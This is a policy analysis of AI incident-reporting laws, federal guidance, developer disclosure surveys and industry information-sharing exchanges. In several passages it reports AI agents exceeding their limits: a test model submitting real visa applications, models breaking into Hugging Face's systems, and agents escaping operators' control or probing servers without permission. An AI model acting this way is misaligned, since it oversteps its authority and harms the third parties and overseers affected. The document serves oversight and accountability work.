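If a developer learns at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 that its model has caused a critical safety incident, its New York report is due by noon on Thursday and its California report by 19 January. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January and has a 72-hour deadline (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

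The fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a fine for those that fail to do so.

The reports can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may add to the report later but, unlike a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, doesn't have to. Neither state asks which products run on the model, so if officials wanted to warn the makers of those products, they would have to ask the developer who they are.

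Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so an injured person or a system provider could report one to the state directly. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

California's yearly summary must be anonymous and combine information from all the incidents that the California Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The state's public list of agency reports gives the first due date as 1 January 2027, in the office's entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may contain little information. Fischer and Presta write that no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met the incident definition that California, New York and Illinois share. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, the office will have difficulty writing an informative summary without revealing which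 company it describes.

### Whether developers must tell anyone else

Neither law requires a developer to tell system providers, deployers or the people harmed. If a frontier model controlling a warehouse robot escapes its operator's control and injures a worker, the developer must tell the state. If forty other companies use the same model in their robots, the developer may warn them, but neither law requires it to. The laws expressly let officials forward the report to some recipients, all of them within government.

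A developer could also bind itself to notify affected customers. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents, and both allow fines for breaking it. If a framework promised to notify customers within a day, the attorney general could enforce that promise. For that reason, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise something vaguer.

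New York's office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The law's examples include plans and protocols for sharing information after a critical safety incident. If the office required every such plan to cover the companies that build on the model, it would fill most of this gap without new legislation. The office will also have the names of three people at each large developer who must answer government inquiries. New York will publish the list of developers without these contacts, so a robot company with an urgent question would still have to find someone to ask.

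SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. This protection doesn't cover an engineer who warns a customer.

As passed, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required the developer of a high-risk system to tell the attorney general and all *known* deployers about discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them. The legislature later postponed the act's start. Under this provision, the hiring-tool company would have had to warn the employers that use its tool. Ninety days is a long time in recruitment, but the provision shows that a state law can require notice down the chain. Because it covers only known deployers, companies wouldn't have to find customers they can't identify.

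Much older laws about personal data do the most for the people harmed. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals when a security breach exposes certain types of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers and copies patient records, the patients should get a letter, normally from the clinic, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The rejected job applicants would get no letter, because the hiring tool misjudged their data without exposing it.

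### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has escaped or attacked someone. Fischer and Presta confirmed this on 30 November. Over the previous two months, the White House had demanded such reports, begun building a system to receive them, and then tried to make reporting less risky for companies.

In an Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had formed in late September, then told developers to disclose incidents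 immediately and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not say what the consequences would be (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is still credible because one of the four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair. The FTC can already pursue a company for misrepresenting its product's safety by concealing known dangers. A developer would be unwise to ignore a request from Ferguson, who decides whether to investigate it, even without a statute requiring it to comply.

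On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force also put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of creating a reporting system for developers, which is meant to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

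The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. Hoefer describes the central idea as a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

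The practices create channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. Companies that follow them would also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This would produce a far more useful record than the short statement California asks for. The visa applications seem to qualify as a control incident, although they fall far below California's threshold. But the practices cover training and evaluation, so they would do little for companies whose problems begin after a model's release.

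State law could give federal guidance more force than it has alone. California and New York let state offices designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but violating it breaks state law. Michael's system might eventually qualify. Under California's law, the developer might then report only to federal officials, while New York's requires it to send the state a copy at the same time.

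The administration's task force met on 12 November to discuss standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), which cites Reuters. The act's safe harbour was nearing expiry at the time.

The task force also advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. Agencies can ignore this advice, and like antitrust guidance, it does not prevent state or private lawsuits. Michael was still working with companies on common reporting protocols at that point. The advice covered voluntary reports,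 although the task force had said a month earlier that developers must disclose.

| Measure | Who receives the information | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rule on cybersecurity incidents | Investors and the public, within four business days of the company judging the incident material | Yes, if their shares are publicly traded |
| State laws on data breaches | People whose data a breach exposed; sometimes regulators | Yes |
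| The task force's October demand | Federal government | No federal law clearly backs it |
| Michael's reporting system | Federal officials | Not yet finished in mid-November |
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | The three agencies | No |
| The November advice on liability | No new recipient | No, it is advice to agencies |

Several bills are before Congress. Merken and Scarcella report that one would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and that a Senate proposal would have developers show that they take reasonable precautions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes expectations about reporting serious incidents, according to RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software.

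Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, and that existing law may not cover agents that act on their own. People can sue only if they know that something harmed them and have some idea who was responsible. If confidential reports go only to officials, many people who were harmed will never find out, so a policy based on lawsuits needs more notice to affected parties than one based on regulators.

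### Proposals to widen reporting

Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, examines the state and EU rules. Several places already had reporting laws, but the public learned about that summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that their agents had attacked. California officials said that even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. EU rules led to a report to the authorities, but they don't require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

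Kara recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
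7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons

The last recommendation would do the most to change who is told. At present, a developer could discover why its agent escaped from a test and repair its own systems without telling other developers, leaving them exposed to the same failure. Lessons are easier to share than incident reports because they can leave out whom the agent attacked and what the developer's engineers wrote to each other. Rivals only need to know how an agent can get out, for example through a software-update server, and how to block that route.

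Who learns of an investigation's findings depends on what "industry" means. Kara is mainly concerned that other developers don't hear what investigators find. But a company that builds agents on someone else's model may run its own tests on its own servers and have the same weakness. It should receive the lesson too, unless the details would help attackers more than they would help recipients.

Better attribution would help victims inform developers. If the owner of a hacked server can tell which developer's model attacked it, the owner can complain to that developer the same day. Without attribution, the developer may learn about the attack only if it happens to check its own logs.

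The near-miss proposal goes against the advice of the Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary sharing for early warnings. The Forum's concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, since AI agents probably exceed their limits in minor ways all the time. But recent experience supports Kara's position on the most serious near misses. Under current state laws, a developer whose model has demonstrated that it can break into other companies could still be free to decide whether to tell the state.

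A group organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a longer set of proposals, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), in November. The group is more supportive of SB 53, which it sees as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies design their own safety practices and government checks what they say. It wants California to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, and to decide early how the state will sort incident reports. It also writes that further policy should follow SB 53.

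Singer and colleagues focus mostly on what reaches the government, while Kara also wants the government to share the lessons it learns. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, because an office won't find many lessons in reports it can't sort, and companies have little reason to write good reports if the office only collects them. Some of the Carnegie group now have a direct stake in the result. One writer has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

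The main argument against wider duties is their cost to companies. SB 53's findings say the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they also say such companies may pose catastrophic risks later. This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Filling in California's short report might take a small company two hours. A six-week independent investigation by three people would take about 720 hours, and monitoring a product continuously could take even more. It makes sense to exempt small companies from investigations and continuous monitoring, but much less sense to exempt them from reporting a serious incident they already know about, or from forwarding a supplier's warning to their customers, which may take a single email.

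Exempting smaller companies also leaves out a growing part of the problem. Matias and Zhang note that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools had been deployed by early 2026, and that half of the agents downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments. Many of the companies that make these tools have never trained a frontier model, so neither state law requires anything of them.

### How voluntary texts name the recipients

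Voluntary texts tend to name a wider range of recipients than the laws do, but in vaguer words. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) says that organisations should communicate incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities". In an appendix, the term "AI actors" covers companies that design, supply, buy or operate AI, as well as users, people affected by a system's decisions and the general public. Read broadly, the framework would have the developer in the hiring case inform the platform, the hiring-tool company, the employers and the applicants.

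But the framework leaves each organisation to decide who is "relevant". A developer could decide that only its direct customers are relevant and believe that it had followed the advice. The framework explicitly mentions affected communities, which makes that reading a little harder to defend. Even so, a notice to a community may not reach the person who was harmed. The developer could satisfy the framework by publishing a general notice about career gaps that the woman who lost the job never sees.

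NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It suggests reviewing each incident afterwards to check that staff followed the procedures for informing relevant AI actors and, where applicable, legal and regulatory bodies. This adds regulators but doesn't repeat the phrase about affected communities. It is more practical in one respect, because someone has to check whether the messages were sent.

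In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. It asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with industry, governments, civil society and academia. "Industry" presumably includes the hiring-tool company, but the code doesn't single out companies that depend on the model. It also doesn't list the people harmed as recipients. At most, they could be sources of reports, since the code encourages developers to let users and outsiders report problems.

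The Frontier Model Forum uses the loosest wording, calling for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". All four texts would be more useful if they required a company to write down in advance whom it considers relevant and why. A system provider left off the list could then see this and object before an incident.

### China and other countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information public by the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The largest gaps included learning from incidents and exchanging information across borders. The conference is based in Beijing, and contributors to its assessment include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as researchers from Europe.

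In China, incident information goes mostly to the state. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. South Korea's AI Basic Act similarly requires developers of very large models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry.

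China's 2021 rules on security flaws in software and network equipment require companies to share information with the government and both up and down the supply chain. The American AI laws have no equivalent. A company that finds a flaw in its product must tell the industry ministry within two days and, if the flaw comes from a component, must tell the component's supplier immediately. If users have to install a repair, the company must tell those who may be affected, and the rules expressly count downstream manufacturers as users. The rules would not cover a model that has started to mark down career gaps, because that is a fault of judgement rather than a security flaw. They also give the state early knowledge of flaws that its own hackers might use, which is a good reason not to copy the two-day deadline along with the rest.

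The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibilities according to how much each party actually controls models and applications, what information it can access and how well it can respond. This approach is close to the ability-to-act test, and it would give the companies between the developer and the public a much larger role than any of the American measures do.

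## Surveys of what developers disclose, and to whom

The law lets developers decide whether to warn most of their customers, so their policies and habits matter a good deal. Six recent surveys cover parts of the subject. Four rely mainly on what developers publish or submit, one on press coverage of incidents, and one on incidents at cloud services. None set out to measure whether a developer warns the companies that build on its model, so any evidence about those warnings is indirect.

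### Written policies

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They recorded whether each framework described each of several practices clearly, vaguely or not at all. Six frameworks clearly described channels for reporting problems, and eight clearly described bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents.

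Sidhu and colleagues ticked "downstream attribution" only for Microsoft and NVIDIA. The other nine frameworks didn't mention it. Sidhu and colleagues don't define the term, but they include notes on the two companies. NVIDIA's framework says that its models put watermarks (hidden signals that software can detect) into their output, so that people can tell where it came from. Microsoft released a tool called Azure AI Foundry Observability, which customers can use to monitor their own AI applications. Judging by these notes, the term seems to mean something narrower than tracing a fault into customers' products and telling those customers about it.

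Somebody who finds a harmful fake image could use its watermark to identify the model and complain to the developer. With a monitoring tool like Microsoft's, the hiring-tool company might notice that its scores shifted on a particular date. But a ranked list of applicants is unlikely to carry a watermark, and a customer with a monitoring tool still has to discover the fault alone. A developer could earn the tick without ever sending a warning, while one that emails every customer within an hour could miss it because its framework doesn't describe the practice. The figure of two in 11 is therefore very little help in estimating how many developers notify their customers.

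Sidhu and colleagues note that public frameworks don't show everything a company does internally. The frameworks also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues found no clear reporting channel or incident process in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, but Meta has since published a fuller framework that mentions major incidents.

### Notice to governments, rivals and the public

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, includes the newer Meta framework in its evidence. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. One of the index's 37 indicators covers serious incident reporting and notices to governments. The table compares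 the findings for that indicator with those in the previous edition, from late 2025.

| Company | Notice to governments | Reports to the public | Change since late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A framework for identifying serious incidents and reporting them by the legal deadlines | Three reports on misuse in 2025 | The framework is new; the earlier promise covered only models that need stronger protection |
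| OpenAI | "No policy" | Nine reports on misuse since February 2024 | The earlier edition had no information on notices to governments |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to tell authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public | One report on misuse, in January 2025 | None |
| Meta | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" | Would update its preparedness report after a major incident | Both are new |
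| xAI | No information | A general aim of "public transparency" | None |
| Z.ai | Chinese law requires reports on unlawful content; the company also says it keeps 24-hour contacts with agencies | None listed | None |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | The same Chinese law | None listed | None |
| Mistral | No information | No information | Not in the earlier edition |

The most surprising answer came from OpenAI, which told the institute that no written requirement obliges it to notify any external body. But OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice and is subject to California's SB 53, so it does have to report some incidents. The answer presumably describes its internal policies. A few weeks later, OpenAI went further than those policies and disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office and the public, which nobody relying on the survey answer would have expected.

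Google DeepMind's written commitment to give notice applies when a model develops dangerous capabilities. If a model became good at designing weapons, the company might give notice before anyone came to harm. The commitment wouldn't cover a model that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants, because marking people down for career gaps isn't a dangerous capability.

"No information" seems to mean that the institute's staff found no separate company policy. The same index records that Mistral signed the Code of Practice and that xAI signed its safety and security chapter, which contains the promise to report serious incidents. For the three Chinese companies, the index mostly describes the law. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought that binding rules, including those on incident reporting, gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some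 indicators. That may be right, but a legal duty doesn't show how often companies file reports.

The index records some information sharing between rivals. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared the kinds of safety information their agreement covers, but it didn't say which companies had shared information or what sorts of incident it covered. The Future of Life Institute can't independently check this or any other claim in the index, so it has to assume that official statements are true.

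The indicator's definition covers sharing with government bodies, peer organisations and the public, but not with customers. The survey's question about emergencies also has no option for warning customers. Companies can say that they are able to roll back a model, restrict it, run drills, follow a written plan or reach government agencies within 24 hours, but they would have to report customer warnings under "Other".

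OpenAI's answer under "Other" described rolling back models and coordinating its research, legal and communications teams, but didn't mention telling customers. This is only weak evidence that telling customers isn't a standard part of its response, because the question was about the company's emergency capabilities in general. As an example, OpenAI cited an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, which it withdrew and then explained in public. A system provider that read the explanation would have learned about the fault without any private notice.

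Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. These grades are of little use here because they cover ten indicators, including whether the company answered the institute's survey.

### Private and public disclosure

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses on information that reaches the public. Published in April, it draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 organisations. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists them as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Partnership on AI's assessment breaks four practices into 19 processes. One of the four practices is reporting incidents and violations of the developer's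 usage policies.

The leading organisations made "moderate" progress on that practice between 2025 and 2026, and the rest made "limited" progress. These ratings measure change from a low starting point. In their 2025 baseline, Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers monitored for misuse and handled software security flaws in fairly uniform ways, but they found little evidence that developers shared summaries of their monitoring results.

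Partnership on AI found that developers voluntarily share information about some security incidents, privately and publicly, and that this helps others detect threats faster. Wider harms to users and society often go unreported. For example, developers publish figures on child sexual abuse material, but outsiders can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how often serious incidents happen.

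The report also criticizes what it describes as a move towards private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws, arguing that private information can't create the trust and accountability that public information does. This is a fair objection to sending everything to a government office. For the hiring-tool company, though, it matters more whether it is among the recipients. A private email from the developer would help it more than a public notice it might overlook, but a private report to the AI Office or to a group of rival developers wouldn't help it at all.

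The move to private disclosure also makes surveys of public documents harder to interpret. Suppose a developer publishes ten incident notices one year, and the next year publishes two and sends eight more directly to the 500 companies that need them. Its customers are better informed, but a survey of its website would record an 80% fall in disclosure.

That caution also applies to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the list of companies and many of the indicators changed between editions, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies prepared their own transparency reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report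 2026* (2026) also notes that transparency declined in 2025, while documented reports of AI incidents increased.

The 2025 edition added indicators on monitoring, but a company's total also reflects what it discloses about training data, computing power, energy use and other topics, so a high total doesn't mean that customers hear about incidents. How people use models after release and what effects the models have were among the topics companies disclosed least about. This is roughly the information that would reveal a fault like the one in the hiring case.

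The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy. If so, large customers may also be able to negotiate contracts that require developers to notify them of incidents. However, the sample includes only four such companies, and companies that prepared their own reports also scored higher, so some of the difference may reflect the effort they put into reporting.

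### What companies said after incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses the AI Incident Database to examine what companies do after something has gone wrong, which policies and transparency scores don't show. The study uses a copy downloaded on 10 March 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mostly from the press. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a company responsible for developing or deploying the system.

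Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response. But Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five were official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer. The others recorded what victims, schools or legislators had said, or quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator. If each of the five concerned a different incident, about one incident in 200 had such a response. None of the five explained what the company had learned in enough detail to help others avoid the same failure.

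Richards and colleagues compare incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer with all other incidents, rather than giving separate response rates for developers and deployers. The single-organisation incidents made up almost 45% of the database but only 33% of the cases with a tagged response, which suggests that companies respond less often when there is nobody else to blame. However, converting the percentages into approximate numbers gives a different picture.

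| Who developed and deployed the system | Incidents | With a tagged response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known organisation did both | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Both unknown | 90 | 14 | 16% |
| All other cases | 439 | 18 | 4% |

The gap comes almost entirely from incidents where both parties were unknown. About 80% of those involved deepfakes, and the tagged responses came from people such as parents and lawmakers, since no company had come forward. Without those incidents, the rate is about 4% whether or not one organisation did both jobs. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to think a company is more or less likely to respond when it shares responsibility with another.

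Richards and colleagues found no response from the largest technology companies to incidents involving their language models when other businesses had deployed them. In one case, an AI-generated sitcom on the streaming site Twitch produced a transphobic and homophobic routine. When a large company had deployed its own model and a similar incident occurred, it did respond. Richards and colleagues suggest that the shift towards deployment by third parties may have made it easier for the largest companies to avoid answering for their models. Another possible reason is that journalists contact the company whose name is on the product.

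Companies that did answer often pointed to someone else in the chain. After researchers found that a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised, the maker's spokesperson said customers could tailor it to their own practice. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. Neither answer would help another customer find out whether it had the same problem.

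Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully when they harm an organisation than when they harm individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay produced racist messages, but when a different incident harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that bargaining power affects who gets an explanation.

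The 5% that Richards and colleagues found is a measure of public accountability. The database can't show how often companies warn their customers privately, because it depends on English-language press coverage and a few very active contributors. A supplier's email to 50 hospitals would appear only if somebody gave it to a journalist. Editors also started tagging responses years after the earliest incidents.

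### Reports that start with people

Developers may also have nothing to pass on because they don't know about a fault. Yan and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people reported 38.3% of cloud incidents, a figure Sidhu and colleagues cite. Some of those people may have been the cloud company's own engineers, so the share reported by customers may be lower.

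The figure probably understates how much monitoring misses, because a study of recorded incidents leaves out the ones that nobody noticed. If there were 1,000 recorded incidents and another 500 that nobody noticed, monitors would have caught 617 of 1,500, or 41%, instead of the 62% in the records. They would probably catch an even smaller share of changes in judgement like the career-gap fault.

So a developer needs reports from deployers and users to learn about such faults, and the other surveys suggest that developers have made some kinds of report much easier to send than others. Partnership on AI found that developers prioritize feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns. Bug bounties are more common than clear reporting channels in the 11 frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues read, and Pratt and Tanjaya found few incentives besides bounties to give feedback. Someone who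 discovers a way to steal a customer's data can report it to a dedicated team and may get paid, but if the hiring-tool company discovers that career gaps now lower an applicant's score, it may have only a general feedback form.

A company that reports an incident to an AI developer may not hear back. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers disclosed little about how they follow up on feedback. If its first report gets no answer, the company has less reason to spend a day preparing a second.

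### Notice to system providers and deployers

The surveys differ in which recipients they cover, and most would miss a private warning.

| Survey | Who receives the information it covers | Whether it would detect a private warning to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sidhu and colleagues | Mainly the developer, from users and researchers | Only if the framework describes the practice |
| Future of Life Institute | Governments, rivals and the public | Only if the developer mentions it |
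| Partnership on AI | Mainly the public | Only if someone publishes it |
| Wan and colleagues | The public | Only if the developer discloses it |
| Richards and colleagues | The public, through the press | Only if a journalist reports it |
| Yan and colleagues | The cloud company | No, because it counts reports coming in |

The first four surveys overlap heavily. All of them cover Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and they draw on many of the same kinds of document. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent surveys would be. They barely cover smaller developers or companies that run open-weight models on their own servers.

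Together, the surveys suggest that developers' public commitments on incidents are mostly about governments and security, and that few developers, if any, clearly promise to warn system providers or deployers. They also suggest that a behavioural fault, like the one in the hiring case, is less likely to be passed on than a security flaw. Some developers may send prompt warnings under contracts that no outsider has read, so the surveys don't show that customers are left uninformed.

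To find out, researchers would need to ask the recipients, which none of the six surveys did. They could ask 200 system providers whether a model update in the past year had changed how their product behaved, how they learned of the change, and whether the developer already knew. They could put the same questions to the deployers those providers supply, to see how many of the warnings reached them.

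## Exchanges through which companies share incident information

A company can also learn about other companies' incidents through an exchange. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have run one since March 2025, but companies that only build on their models can't join. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a group of technology companies proposed in August 2026, would admit companies that only build on others' models. FLARE-AI, an online form that researchers published in June, lets anyone who finds a flaw send one report to many organisations without becoming a member.

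| | Forum's agreement | SAFE, as proposed | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Six developers | Developers, deployers, customers, cloud and tool providers, researchers; governments as observers | Anyone who finds a flaw |
| What they share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, if they choose to | Break-ins and leaks involving AI, and certain near misses, as a duty of membership | Any flaw or incident |
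| Who receives it | Other members | Affected organisations, then SAFE, then sometimes the public | The developers, coordinators and registries that the reporter picks |
| What recipients may do with it | Nine uses, all for safety or security | Look for recurring failures and publish advice | Whatever their own policies allow |
| Who runs it | The Forum | An independent body | Researchers, using open-source software |
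| Known results | Improvements at member firms, without figures | None | Trials of early versions |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year on the terms of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also practised with information that was already public, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its reports on misuse. These alerts mainly saved the researchers from having to find the material themselves.

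The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws*, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data
- *threats*, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- *capabilities of concern*, such as skill at hacking, at acting without human control, or at helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

Members may share this information but don't have to. A firm that finds an embarrassing jailbreak can still keep it to itself.

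A report about the career-gap fault would probably be out of place, because the fault concerns job applications and the Forum describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to manage risks to national security and public safety. Read literally, though, the first category might cover it, since that category includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality" and nobody intended the model to mark down people who had cared for a parent.

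The members also agreed on how a recipient may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for odd behaviour, looking for weaknesses in the firm's own systems, improving its safeguards, testing its models, training them to close known safety gaps, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, and preparing incident plans.

The limits on use address the fear that a rival will use a warning to its own advantage. If one member reports that its model has become very good at finding software flaws, another member may test its own model for the same skill, but may not use the report to make that model better at hacking. This rule is difficult to enforce because engineers can't forget what they have read, but a firm that openly broke it would presumably stop receiving reports.

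The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members had shared. The Forum also drew on the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for *dual-use prompts*, questions that a biology student and an attacker might both ask. In May, the Forum said the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

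The Forum has not said how many reports members sent, how quickly they sent them, or what changed as a result, which makes that claim harder to judge.

The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It is also exploring what to share with governments and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

System providers and deployers are outside the agreement, and the Forum has announced no plan to admit them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell products built on AI models, but they belong to the Forum as developers. The Forum says it keeps the scope narrow to bring together the teams building technical fixes for the most serious risks, and that these teams keep taking part because they get information they can use. It also says that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if participants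 fear regulators, competitors or lawsuits.

That is a good reason not to give the chatbot platform the wording of a dangerous jailbreak, but a weaker reason not to tell it that the jailbreak exists. The Forum warns that information can fail to reach those who most need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it, and this largely applies to the platform. Warning customers is also not one of the nine permitted uses, so a member that learns of a flaw from a rival can repair its own model but might need the rival's agreement before telling the companies that build on that model.

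### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company NVIDIA launched in July 2026 to develop open security tools. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, opened the draft for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Contributors came from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into the month before.

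The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. SAFE's membership could be as broad. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) quotes a list from the draft that includes deployers, business customers, operators of critical infrastructure, and "evaluation, hosting, cloud and tool providers". In the hiring case, every company from the developer to the employer could apply for membership.

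Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Companies would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by explaining that its agent had mistaken a real server for part of a test.

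Suppose a member learns on Monday 11 January 2027 that its agent has entered another company's server, and that SAFE's deadlines run from that day. The member would notify the other company as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a proposed limit of 72 hours for notifying customers, which would end on Thursday. The confidential report to SAFE would be due four business days later, on Friday. If publication was appropriate, the member would publish the basic facts by 10 February, and it would report on its repairs by 11 April.

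This order makes sense because the people who can limit the damage hear about the incident before the people who will study it. None of the American AI laws described so far requires the first two notices.

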